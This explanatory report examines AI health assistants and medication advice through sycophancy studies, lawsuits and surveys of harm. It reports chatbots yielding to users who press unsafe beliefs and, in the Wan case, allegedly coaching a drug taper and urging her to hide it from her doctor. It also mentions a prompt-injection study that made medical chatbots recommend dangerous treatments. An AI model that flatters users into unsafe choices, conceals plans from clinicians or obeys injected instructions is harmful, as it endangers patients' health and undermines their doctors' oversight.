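Part of what looks like automation bias may be a readiness to take anyone's advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice made participants less accurate whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a person.

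### When the assistant agrees

People often ask about a medicine with an answer already in mind. Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested how lay people respond when an AI agrees or disagrees with them. Each of the 81 participants read eight descriptions of symptoms, picked one of three diagnoses for each, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded recommendation, supposedly from an AI, and chose again. The researchers made the recommendation agree with each participant's first choice in four cases and disagree in the other four.

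When the recording disagreed with their diagnosis, participants changed it 45.7% of the time, compared with 1.2% when it agreed. Agreement raised their confidence by 0.96 points on average, while disagreement lowered it by only 0.09. They took an average of 2.7 seconds to decide after agreement and 6.0 seconds after disagreement. A warm, human-like voice and a flat, mechanical one had no detectable difference in effect, although participants rated the human-like voice as more trustworthy.

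Röthlingshöfer and colleagues see confirmation bias in the lopsided change in confidence, meaning that people give more weight to evidence for what they already believe. But someone without that bias could respond in much the same way. Suppose a person is 60% sure of one diagnosis and thinks the other two equally likely. They believe the AI is right 80% of the time and that its errors fall evenly on the two wrong options. If it agrees with them, their confidence should rise to

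(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 92%.

If it names another diagnosis, they should switch, and their confidence in the new one should be

(0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1) ≈ 67%.

That is slightly higher than the 60% they started with, and participants who switched became slightly more confident (by 0.24 points). The sample was mostly under 35 and came largely from the researchers' own networks, and no participants were judging their own symptoms. The experiment is better evidence that lay people readily defer to an AI than that they respond irrationally to agreement.

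Agreement from an assistant, though, is evidence that a user is right only if the assistant would have disagreed with a user who was wrong. A sycophantic assistant tells someone who hopes to take ibuprofen that they can, even if the drug is unsafe for them, and the person takes the reply as a second opinion.

Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, measured how far 20 language models give in to a user who holds an unsafe belief and presses it over five messages. They wrote 600 such conversations, a third of them about medicines or treatments that the user wanted. Another language model judged the replies, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample.

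| What the user does | Replies that agree with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| Asks the question | 5.9% |
| Cites their own experience | 58.5% |
| Says friends or family do the same | 39.0% |
| Cites an article, video or post | 73.4% |
| Demands agreement | 75.7% |

The models mostly gave safe advice at first, so they had the medical knowledge. Agreement with the user's belief rose most when users cited their own experience, for example by replying that they had taken ibuprofen for years without trouble. The dip in agreement midway through the conversations is only partly reassuring, because 46.3% of replies at that point neither agreed with the belief nor clearly rejected it. In one conversation about taking two products that both contain paracetamol, the model gave safe advice three times and then agreed with the user.

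In the conversations about medicines and treatments, 82.1% contained at least one unsafe reply. That figure overstates the rate for the assistants most people use, because most of the 20 models were small or older ones that anyone can download. Even the best model, GPT-5.4-Mini, agreed with the unsafe belief at least once in half of all conversations. The judge also counted a reply as unsafe if it gave warnings and then permission. This seems fair for medicines, because someone who wants permission may pay little attention to the warnings.

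In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. A simulated patient described symptoms, received a diagnosis, and then insisted three times on a wrong one without adding any medical facts. On average, the models adopted the patient's belief 23.2% of the time, but the models behind popular free chatbots did so less often. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Claude never accepted an invented disease, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations.

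Those two models still lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy each on medical exam questions when the patient pressed a wrong belief that was close to the truth. This was partly because they sometimes switched to a third diagnosis that nobody had suggested. Across all nine models, the leading diagnosis changed in 65% of conversations when the patient expressed doubt without naming another disease. For most models, a neutral follow-up question changed it much less often. So when a user asks "are you sure?" to check an answer, the model may change it simply because the user expressed doubt. However, the simulated patients used more medical detail than most people would, and the researchers tested diagnoses rather than advice about drugs.

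### Long use and attachment

Some people have personal reasons to prefer an assistant to a professional. KFF found that 36% of users said a major reason they used AI was that they felt more comfortable looking up health topics privately. In the Gallup survey, roughly two in ten had felt ignored or dismissed by a provider, and a similar share were too embarrassed to talk to a person. These people may be reluctant to check an assistant's answer with a doctor, even when the visit is free.

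People may also grow attached to an assistant that is always available and rarely dismisses them, but there is little evidence that this stops them checking its advice. Manoranjan and colleagues cite research in which chatbots often began to validate users only after several turns, and other work suggesting that a chatbot and its user can strengthen each other's false beliefs over a long conversation. Their own test lasted only three rounds of pressure, and Joy and Farhan's only five messages. A lawsuit like the one over the woman who stopped her epilepsy medicine may reveal what one person and a chatbot wrote to each other, but not how often such relationships form. To find out whether attachment reduces checking, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and record what they do with the advice.

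## Documented cases of harm

To show that an assistant's advice injured someone, an investigator has to establish what the person asked, what the assistant replied, whether the person acted on it, what happened to their health, and whether it would have happened anyway. None of the best-known cases has strong evidence on all five points. In a lawsuit, the complaint gives one side's allegations, and lawyers choose which messages to quote. Reporters who read a whole chat log can confirm what the assistant wrote but not why someone died. Doctors can often identify the illness, but they may know about the conversation only from the patient.

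### Bromide in place of table salt

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025), published in *Annals of Internal Medicine: Clinical Cases*, provides the clearest medical evidence. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no history of mental illness and at first said he took no medicines or supplements.

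A man who had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. Bromide was once a common sedative, but it leaves the body slowly, so small daily amounts build up until they affect the brain and skin. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 230 times the upper limit of the normal range (0.9 to 7.3 mg per litre).

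In the first day after his admission, he became more paranoid and began to see and hear things that weren't there. He tried to escape, and the doctors put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. They treated him with fluids, electrolytes and an antipsychotic drug. As his mind cleared, he told them about the bromide and other symptoms that fitted it, including new acne, insomnia, poor coordination and constant thirst. He left hospital after three weeks and was still well without the antipsychotic two weeks later.

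Bromide almost certainly made the patient ill, but ChatGPT's role is much less certain because the doctors never saw his conversation with it. They inferred from the dates that he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

The test shows that ChatGPT could give such an answer, but it doesn't establish that the man received it. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so he may have applied a correct answer about chemistry to his diet. Giving up chloride was also his own idea. Still, a single question about what the substitute was for would probably have exposed the danger.

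### Bowen Wan

In the Wan case, by contrast, the record of the conversation is nearly complete but the cause of death is uncertain. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, died in February 2026 after she stopped taking the epilepsy drug lamotrigine. Her parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 27 October. The New York Times reported on the case the same day, and its reporters had access to all of her ChatGPT transcripts, according to *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* (Cara, 2026).

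Wan had had epilepsy since her youth. Around 2021 her medicines became less effective and she began to have seizures almost every day, according to *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Her doctors tried other drugs, many of which had serious side effects, before lamotrigine brought lasting relief, though she sometimes struggled to find words because of it.

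She opened a ChatGPT account in early 2023 and later told the chatbot that she saw it "as a friend". In 2025 they exchanged about 1,500 messages a week. She wrote mostly in Chinese and asked about relationships, health insurance and medicines.

ChatGPT had already encouraged her to change a dose without medical advice. According to Harrison Dupré's account of the Times report, she had been asking her doctor for a lower dose of an antidepressant, and she asked ChatGPT whether they could cut the pills without telling the doctor. It said yes, and called this a common kind of "self-initiated dosage adjustment" that some doctors tolerate. Several medical professionals told the Times they had never heard of the term, but to a patient it would sound like an established practice.

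Amazon laid Wan off in late 2025, and she needed a new job within months to have a chance of staying in the United States. She worried that her difficulty with words would count against her in interviews, and in January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about lowering her dose of lamotrigine.

Wan's parents say she then went from 400 mg a day to nothing, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). They allege that ChatGPT wrote a 25-day plan for stopping the drug, later sped up the reductions, and repeatedly urged her to continue when she had doubts. On 29 January, before an appointment with her primary care doctor, it allegedly told her not to mention the plan. She also declined a blood test that would have revealed the falling drug level, and ChatGPT praised her "very robust avoidance strategy".

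By 10 February she had stopped completely. She told ChatGPT that she was tired, was having trouble speaking and might be having seizures. According to the complaint, it reassured her that this was only withdrawal, and that the brain usually recovers to be "clearer, lighter" than before the medicine. For someone with epilepsy, possible seizures after stopping a seizure drug are a reason to get medical help at once.

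The reporters who reviewed the logs found that Wan raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times, according to WPXI's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman's death* (2026). If all of these came between the start of January and her death, that is more than three a day. ChatGPT occasionally told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but usually it did not. The reporters' review is separate evidence, and it is stronger than a complaint because they could read messages that the lawyers didn't quote.

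A family friend found Wan's body in her apartment on 14 February, about two days after she died. The medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy (SUDEP). Her lamotrigine level was reportedly far below the therapeutic range, which fits her messages saying she had stopped taking it.

### Why the cause of her death is hard to prove

Doctors diagnose SUDEP when a person with epilepsy dies suddenly, but not from injury or drowning, and the post-mortem finds no other cause. Many of these deaths follow a convulsive seizure at night, when nobody is there to help, but a post-mortem often can't confirm that there was a seizure. Harrison Dupré writes that Wan died of a seizure, which is plausible but goes further than the medical examiner's finding.

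People also die of SUDEP while taking their medicine. The American Academy of Neurology's 2017 guideline estimates the risk at about 1.2 deaths a year for every 1,000 adults with epilepsy, or roughly 1 in 10,000 in any given month. If stopping the drug had no effect, an average patient would be very unlikely to die within days of stopping. But Wan had a history of severe epilepsy, so her risk may have been well above average even on lamotrigine. Her case also became public because she died, whereas people who stop a drug on a chatbot's advice and survive rarely make the news.

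Suppose that stopping a drug multiplies the risk of death over some period by R. Among people who stop and then die, the share who would otherwise have survived that period is

(R − 1) ÷ R.

If stopping lamotrigine doubles the risk of SUDEP, the probability that stopping caused the death is 50%. If it multiplies the risk by ten, the probability is 90%. How much stopping changed Wan's risk depends on what kind of seizures she had, and how often, with and without the drug. According to the same guideline, the odds of SUDEP are about fifteen times as high for people who have three or more convulsive seizures a year as for people who have none. If stopping brought back convulsive seizures that lamotrigine had been preventing, it very probably caused her death. If she was still having convulsive seizures on the drug, or if the possible seizures she described in February were of a milder kind,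 stopping is less likely to have caused it.

Tapering a drug lowers the extra danger of sudden withdrawal, but someone who needs the drug to prevent seizures is unprotected once she stops taking it, however slowly she tapered.

Wan might have stopped even without ChatGPT. She had her own reasons for wanting a lower dose, and she had asked about cutting her antidepressant before. But a person who raises her doubts 158 times hasn't firmly made up her mind, so steady advice to call her neurologist might have changed the outcome. Someone who is 90% sure that stopping caused Wan's death, and 70% sure that she would not have stopped without ChatGPT's encouragement, should be about 63% sure that the encouragement led to her death (0.9 × 0.7). A California court would normally ask instead whether the product was a substantial factor in the harm, even if other things contributed. No court has yet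 tested the family's claim.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Times that it was an "incredibly heartbreaking situation" but involved an early version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Wan mostly used GPT-4o. Cara notes that OpenAI discontinued that model on 13 February 2026, a day before the friend found her body, so it was available throughout her taper. Newer models would not necessarily have acted differently, since GPT-5.4-Mini often gave in to persistent users in Joy and Farhan's test.

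### Scott Winters

Winters v. OpenAI, filed in San Francisco in July 2026, is about false reassurance and advice to rest, not medication. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, survived a massive pulmonary embolism, in which blood clots block the arteries of the lungs. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), filed by his lawyers, quotes many of ChatGPT's messages.

Winters had been unwell since 2022 and felt doctors had largely dismissed his symptoms. He began using GPT-4o in June 2024, at first for everyday questions and general facts about his bowel and prostate conditions. In October 2024 he asked why his thigh went numb. ChatGPT listed possible causes, explained when to seek medical care, and told him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers say such disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer. By early 2025 ChatGPT was offering him a treatment plan,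 and he later uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. It told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and blood pressure, and gave him a recovery programme.

About two weeks before the embolism, Winters described dizzy spells and unstable blood pressure. ChatGPT replied that "your current careful recliner-based micro-recovery is exactly what's buying your future". The lawyers say it also advised him to stay at home and limit his movement, and to treat the condition as serious only after at least eight to ten more episodes. That threshold is their paraphrase, and it is more damning than the message they quote. The word "current" implies that Winters was already resting in the recliner, so the quoted message is evidence that ChatGPT encouraged him to continue, but not that it gave him the idea.

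On 13 July 2025, hours before his collapse, he asked ChatGPT about several symptoms, including tenderness in his groin, and whether he should go to hospital. ChatGPT replied that the tenderness was "very likely another minor piece of the long story" of his gut and pelvic problems. It also drew on his religious faith to reassure him. He then developed palpitations and shortness of breath and called 911. He was drifting in and out of consciousness when he reached hospital.

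Winters makes two independent claims about cause. The first is that staying in the recliner caused the clots. Sitting still for long periods slows blood flow in the legs, and according to the complaint, his doctors said immobility was the likely cause. But this is his lawyers' account of a medical opinion, and clots can have other causes, including cancer and inherited disorders. Small clots in the lungs can cause dizziness, so he may already have had some before he was advised to keep resting. In that case, sending him to a doctor would have been even more important.

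The other claim is that ChatGPT delayed his treatment. Groin tenderness can be a sign of a clot in a large vein, and a doctor who suspected one could have arranged a scan and started a blood thinner. The exchange took place only hours before the embolism, so treatment might not have come in time. But the earlier messages had reassured him for weeks, and his relatives were urging him to get medical care.

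### Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, 19, died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in May 2026. They allege that he used ChatGPT for guidance on combining drugs, and that it encouraged him to take Xanax for nausea caused by kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports that, according to the lawsuit, the combination of kratom, Xanax and alcohol killed him.

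The medical mechanism is easier to explain here than in Wan's case. Sedatives like Xanax, opioids and alcohol can all slow breathing, and they are much more dangerous together. The main uncertainty is how far ChatGPT changed what Nelson did, since he was already taking kratom. According to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, a press release from his parents' lawyers, ChatGPT had encouraged increasingly dangerous behaviour for several months. If he took the Xanax because ChatGPT suggested it for nausea, the advice contributed directly to his death. If he had already planned to take Xanax with kratom, ChatGPT's failure was that it didn't stop him.

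PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* describes a screenshot of ChatGPT refusing to answer the son's questions about recreational drugs. The parents blame the later change from refusing to giving advice on GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and on OpenAI's written instructions for its models, in which they say the company told ChatGPT to inform people about subjects such as drug use without trying to change their minds.

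Harm reduction is a reasonable argument for such an instruction, but accurate information would have included a clear warning against taking Xanax with kratom and alcohol. If ChatGPT recommended Xanax, as the parents allege, it failed by the standards of both harm reduction and a strict refusal policy.

Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* lists legal claims including defective design, negligence and wrongful death. The parents also rely on a California provision against AI advice that appears to come from a licensed professional. That description matches Assembly Bill 489, which became law more than four months after Nelson died, so that claim may fail on timing.

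### David Rosenthal

David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, is suing OpenAI over his mental health treatment. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, told him what doses to take, and reassured him when he decided to ignore his doctor (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, October 2026). He says he was hospitalized for mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT.

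That timing is weak evidence that ChatGPT made him ill. People tend to look for advice when their symptoms are getting worse, so some of them would end up in hospital soon afterwards even if the advice were harmless. His claim would be stronger if his medical records linked the crisis to a particular drug or dose, and the chat log showed that ChatGPT had recommended it shortly before.

### What the cases share and where they differ

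The cases differ most in which part of the story is well established.

| Case | Evidence of what ChatGPT wrote | Evidence of the injury | Main doubt about cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bromide | The patient's account | Blood test and hospital care, in a medical journal | What ChatGPT actually told him |
| Wan | Full transcripts, which reporters read | Medical examiner's finding of SUDEP | Whether she would have died anyway |
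| Winters | Messages his lawyers chose to quote | Embolism, and his doctors' opinion as his lawyers report it | Whether resting in the recliner caused the clots |
| Nelson | His parents' allegations, with some screenshots | Accidental overdose, as his parents' lawyers describe it | Whether he would have combined the drugs anyway |
| Rosenthal | His own allegations | Hospital stay, as he alleges | Whether he was already getting worse |

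Wan, Winters and Nelson had each received a safer reply at some point. ChatGPT sometimes told Wan to see her doctor, it told Winters to consult a professional about his thigh, and it refused to answer Nelson. A test that asked the model one question in a new chat might therefore have found nothing wrong. Joy and Farhan's experiment found a similar pattern, although the conversations in these cases lasted months or years.

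In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. That update can't fully explain these injuries, because Nelson died a month after the withdrawal, Winters got the message about his recliner around the end of June, and Wan began her taper in January 2026. If sycophancy contributed to their injuries, the ordinary version of GPT-4o was also sycophantic enough to do so.

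Lack of access to a doctor doesn't explain the cases well either. Wan had an appointment during her taper and turned down a blood test. Rosenthal had a doctor whose advice he ignored. Winters had seen several doctors but had lost confidence in them. A cheaper clinic might help people who turn to AI because they can't see a doctor, but it would have helped Wan less, because her assistant was allegedly advising her to keep her plan from her doctor.

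All five cases involve ChatGPT, and three involve GPT-4o. This doesn't show that other companies' assistants are safer, because ChatGPT has very many users and the lawsuits are not a random sample of injuries. The Social Media Victims Law Center is involved in the Wan, Winters and Nelson cases, and lawyers trying to show that GPT-4o was defective have good reason to look for clients who used it. A shared legal strategy may also make the complaints sound more alike than the conversations were.

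The errors differed, and so did the replies that might have prevented them. The man who ate bromide needed to be asked what he meant to do with it, Nelson needed a warning about an interaction, and Winters needed to be told to see a doctor. Wan had sometimes received the right advice, but she needed an assistant that repeated it each time she raised a doubt.

None of the cases resembles the most ordinary risk, in which someone on warfarin asks an AI assistant one question about a headache, takes ibuprofen on its advice and bleeds. Lawyers and medical journals would have little reason to take up such a case, because it involves neither a long chat log nor a rare poisoning. Unless a doctor asked where the patient got the idea to take ibuprofen, the hospital would record only a bleed in a patient who had taken two common drugs together.

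## How common the harm is

Nobody knows how many people are injured after following AI health advice. A handful of unusual cases can't establish an injury rate, because that requires knowing the total number of injuries and consultations. AI companies know roughly how many people ask about health, but not what those people took afterward.

### From consultations to injuries

More than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information, according to an OpenAI analysis cited in ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*. (ECRI is an American non-profit that works on patient safety.) Getting from that figure to injuries takes three more numbers:

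injuries per day = people asking × chance of a dangerous answer × chance of acting on it × chance of injury.

Suppose the chance of a dangerous answer is between 1% and 10%, the chance that someone acts on it is between 10% and 50%, and the chance that acting on it causes injury is between 0.1% and 1%. These are guesses, but the evidence doesn't justify much narrower ranges. Multiplying the low ends gives one injury per million people, or 40 a day, while multiplying the high ends gives 500 per million, or 20,000 a day.

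The high figure is hard to believe if the injuries are serious. If a fifth of the users were American, it would mean 4,000 injuries a day in the US, about as many as the emergency visits for adverse drug events that the CDC counts. Hospitals would probably have noticed if those visits had doubled. The low figure would mean eight a day, too few for anyone to notice.

### The Korean survey

The closest thing to a count of the harm is a Korea Consumer Agency survey of 500 adults who had used AI in the past year when buying or taking medicines or supplements. The Korea Daily reports the results as percentages, and most of the numbers of people below are calculated from them.

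| What people reported | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped or changed a prescription without consulting a professional | 22.0% of 500 | 110 |
| Had ill effects after doing so | 50.9% of 110 | 56 |
| – mild symptoms, such as heartburn or indigestion | 27.3% of 110 | 30 |
| – a diagnosed setback in treatment | 19.1% of 110 | 21 |
| – a severe reaction that needed further treatment or medicine | 14.5% of 110 | 16 |
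| Delayed or skipped a hospital visit because they trusted AI | 26.6% of 500 | 133 |
| Spoke to a doctor or pharmacist before buying | 30.0% of 500 | 150 |

These figures don't support The Korea Daily's headline that over half faced "serious side effects". The three kinds of ill effect add up to 67, so some people reported more than one. At most 37 of the 110, about a third, had anything worse than mild symptoms, and that assumes nobody had both a setback and a severe reaction. The 16 people with severe reactions are 3.2% of everyone surveyed.

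The group is also small. If the 110 people were a random sample of those who change a prescription this way, the 95% confidence interval would be about 42% to 60% for ill effects and about 9% to 22% for severe reactions.

Those intervals allow only for chance, and the choice of respondents is a bigger problem. *AI가 큰 병 아니래서 버텼는데* (김, 2026), a feature that a Korean newspaper produced jointly with the agency, reports that the agency surveyed people who had got information about a medicine from AI and then bought or taken a product. Someone an assistant had persuaded to take nothing would have qualified only if they had taken something on another occasion. The survey therefore provides little information about the people AI was most likely to have helped.

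It also had no comparison group, and people misuse medicines without AI too. In 서울신문's *약물 남용 위험 알면서도…성인 6명 중 1명 “약 더 먹어도 된다* (2026), about one Korean adult in six thought it acceptable to take more of a medicine than directed to get the effect they wanted. Many got their information about medicines from friends, advertisements or social media. Suppose 40% of people who stop a prescription on a friend's advice also feel worse afterwards. Then 44 of the 110 would have felt worse anyway, and AI would account for only about 12 of the 56 cases. But if AI persuaded many people to stop who would otherwise have carried on, it could be responsible for nearly all 56.

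Respondents also had to judge for themselves what had made them ill. Heartburn is a common reason to stop taking a tablet, so some may have blamed the assistant's advice for heartburn they already had. They could also miss harm, because someone who stops a blood pressure drug may feel well while their blood pressure rises.

A further 7.2% of those who took a medicine or supplement that AI had recommended reported reactions such as hives and dizziness. Most respondents had bought ordinary medicines (76.2%) or supplements (63.8%), and 15.6% had bought prescription drugs. Correctly chosen medicines also cause reactions, so the 7.2% includes both harm from bad advice and side effects that might have followed a pharmacist's recommendation too.

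The 26.6% who delayed or skipped a hospital visit are an equally mixed group. 김 describes a man in his thirties who took a medicine that AI recommended for stomach pain and later learned that his condition was serious, whereas staying home with a cold does no harm. 김 also reports that harm of this kind is rising sharply, but a single survey can't show a trend.

In the US, SingleCare, a company that offers prescription discounts, surveyed 1,000 people. It found that 46% had asked AI about medicines and that 49% of AI users had changed how they took a medicine because of its guidance. The 46% is about twice the share of adults in the Pew survey who had asked a chatbot about treatments, so SingleCare may have reached unusually keen users. The 49% does not measure harm, because it includes beneficial changes, such as starting to take a tablet with food as the leaflet instructs.

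### Why reporting systems miss it

Drug regulators learn of bad reactions through reports that focus on the medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) consumer form has questions about the product, the dose and the reaction, and space to describe what happened. A chatbot would come up only if the person mentioned it in that description, and someone would have to search the descriptions to count such reports. US poison centres sort medication mistakes into types, such as a double dose or the wrong medicine, which don't show who suggested the dose or medicine.

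Totals from such systems can't show why reports increased. A centre under South Korea's drug regulator received a record 5,250 reports of reactions to health supplements in 2025, and another 3,591 in the first half of 2026, according to 이지민 (2026), in *건강기능식품 부작용 신고, 2025년 5250건 ‘최다’*. Many Koreans now buy supplements after consulting AI, which may have contributed to the increase, but people may also be buying more supplements overall or reporting reactions more readily.

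Databases of AI incidents have the opposite weakness, because their entries identify the AI but often involve no patient. One entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Medical AI Chatbots Vulnerable to Prompt Injection Attacks, Risking Harmful Advice* (2026), describes a South Korean study of prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into the text that a model reads. The researchers got chatbots to recommend dangerous treatments, including drugs contraindicated in pregnancy, in more than 90% of attempts. The study tested only what the chatbots could be made to recommend. Counting such entries would measure news coverage of AI risks more than injuries.

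South Korea's 376 public reports of dangerous AI output can't provide a rate either. 박 reports that they came from a contest that ended with an awards ceremony, and people looking for bad answers will find more of them than ordinary users do. Expert reviewers judged three of the reports especially dangerous. The country now has a permanent website for reporting bad answers and a separate centre that advises people who have been harmed. It makes sense to separate these services because most bad answers injure nobody.

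In the US, ECRI (2026) expanded its Problem Reporting Network in August to record and investigate AI errors. Healthcare providers can use it to report risks from AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes the expansion as an attempt to fill a "critical clinical data gap". According to *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026), ECRI also plans to work with the agency on tracking AI medical devices in hospitals. It is looking for hospitals to help develop the method.

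These efforts should reveal more about software that hospitals buy than about advice people get at home. If a chatbot approved ibuprofen and the person then had a bleed, the network would learn of it only if somebody connected the two and sent in a report. Hospitals already struggle to recognize and report more visible injuries. ECRI ranked "lack of recognition and reporting of harm events" fifth on its 2026 list of patient safety concerns, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-fueled misdiagnoses, rural care barriers are 2026's top patient safety threats*.

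### What ECRI's top ranking rests on

In January 2026 ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first among the year's health technology hazards, ahead of counterfeit medical products and sudden losses of hospital computer systems. ECRI's *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026) defines a hazard as something that "might, under certain circumstances, place patients or users at risk", and notes that its topics aren't necessarily the most frequently reported or the most severe, so the ranking doesn't mean that chatbots injure more patients than anything else on the list.

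ECRI's staff nominate hazards based on incident investigations, device tests, hospital visits, research, conversations with people who work with the equipment, and thousands of problem reports. Reviewers from inside and outside the organisation then choose ten, weighing how severe, frequent and widespread each hazard is, how hard it is to recognise, how much publicity it is likely to attract, and whether it can be prevented. Every hazard on the list must be preventable to some degree, but any one of the other five criteria can justify including it, so a hazard could in principle be listed for its likely publicity alone.

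Even without the publicity, there would be a strong case for ranking chatbots first on ECRI's hazard list, because very many people use them and a missing warning is hard to notice. ECRI also ran its own tests, but only on general chatbots. According to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI deliberately left out specialised products such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence.

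Most of the errors ECRI publicised would matter mainly in a hospital. One chatbot approved placing a return electrode over the shoulder blade, where it could cause burns. This electrode is a pad that carries current safely out of the body during electrosurgery. Other chatbots recommended poor-quality medical supplies or invented body parts. These examples show that chatbots give dangerous answers, but not how often, and ECRI's testers were not treating real patients.

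Blum's *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in a webcast that chatbots had not "suddenly turned dangerous", a more measured view than the ranking might suggest. He was concerned that people stop questioning answers that feel helpful and definite. The ranking is best read as expert advice about where hospitals should direct their attention this year.

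### The injuries that assistants prevent

If an assistant prevents a bleed by warning someone on warfarin not to take ibuprofen, nobody files a report. Case reports and lawsuits would therefore make assistants look harmful even if they prevented many more injuries than they caused.

Suppose 1,000 people on warfarin ask an assistant about a headache. It wrongly approves ibuprofen for 50 of them, and everyone follows its advice. Whether the assistant has done harm depends on what they would have taken if they hadn't asked it.

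| Would have taken ibuprofen without the assistant | Take it with the assistant | Net effect |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50 | 150 fewer |
| 50 | 50 | No change |
| 20 | 50 | 30 more |

An investigator who looked only for AI errors would find the same 50 people in every row.

Some users can't pay for a doctor's visit and would otherwise have to guess. ECRI expects rising costs and the closure of hospitals and clinics to push more people towards chatbots, and it counts barriers to rural care among the year's main threats to patients. Comparing an assistant with a doctor isn't relevant for someone who can't see one, although they may still be able to read a leaflet or ask a pharmacist.

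For most people, the alternative to a chatbot is a web search, and Bean's experiment is the best available comparison. Chatbots from 2024 gave people no overall advantage over their usual sources, though newer assistants that ask more questions might do better. The experiment didn't test choices of medicine, so we can't tell from it whether chatbots increase or reduce medication errors.

Professionals also make mistakes, as the experts on weight-loss surgery and Lyell's medical students did, so it would be unfair to expect assistants to make none. But for a question about a painkiller, the most important comparison is with a pharmacist who can ask what else the customer takes, and written answers and simulated prescribing are poor substitutes for that.

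Kikuchi and colleagues surveyed people who had used chatbots for health information, and almost all of them found the information at least somewhat helpful. Some will have had good reason, such as an assistant persuading them to see a doctor in time. But their satisfaction is only weak evidence that the advice was safe. The reported results of the Korean survey leave out a possible benefit, since they include visits that people delayed because of AI but not visits that AI prompted.

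### The comparison that would settle it

To find the net effect, researchers would have to compare people who have access to an assistant with similar people who don't, and count every medication error and injury in both groups. If they left out people who never asked a question, they would miss injuries caused by a lack of advice. Comparing users with non-users would be misleading, because people who feel ill or take many medicines have more to ask about.

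Random assignment would solve this, but serious injuries are rare enough to make a trial very large. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

people, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares harmed in the two groups. The table shows what it would take to detect a one-fifth increase in harm. The first baseline is a rough annual figure from the CDC's count of emergency visits, and the other two are assumptions.

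| Outcome over the trial | Without an assistant | With an assistant | People in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit for an adverse drug event, all adults | 0.45% | 0.54% | 95,000 |
| The same, among high-risk patients | 5% | 6% | 8,100 |
| Any medication error | 20% | 24% | 1,700 |

A trial of medication errors among people on high-risk drugs looks affordable if the control group doesn't use an assistant. Pharmacists would judge the errors without knowing who had the assistant. But researchers can't stop the control group from opening ChatGPT, so they could only encourage the other group to use an assistant. If that raised use from 35% to 65%, the difference between the groups would be about a third of what it would be if everyone in one group and no one in the other used an assistant. Even the smallest trial in the table would then need roughly 18,000 people in each group.

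A cheaper study could start in emergency departments. Staff would ask patients with an adverse drug event whether they had consulted AI about a medicine in the week before their symptoms began, and put the same question to patients who had come in with, say, a broken wrist. If 10% of the first group and 5% of the second said yes, the odds of having consulted AI would be about 2.1 times as high among those with a drug injury:

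(0.10 ÷ 0.90) ÷ (0.05 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 2.1.

A ratio below one would suggest that assistants prevent more of these injuries than they cause. The researchers would need to compare patients with similar prescriptions, because someone who takes eight medicines has more reason to consult an assistant and a higher risk of injury. They would also need to count only conversations from before the bleed started, since many patients will have asked an assistant about the bleed itself before reaching hospital.

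## What reduces unsafe reliance

Researchers can test a remedy by measuring whether it changes what an assistant writes or what people decide to do, without counting injuries. A remedy can target the answer, the conversation that produces it, the user's judgement of it, or the decision to take the medicine. Warnings are a natural place to start because they are easy to add and act mainly on the user's judgement.

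### Disclaimers and reading the question back

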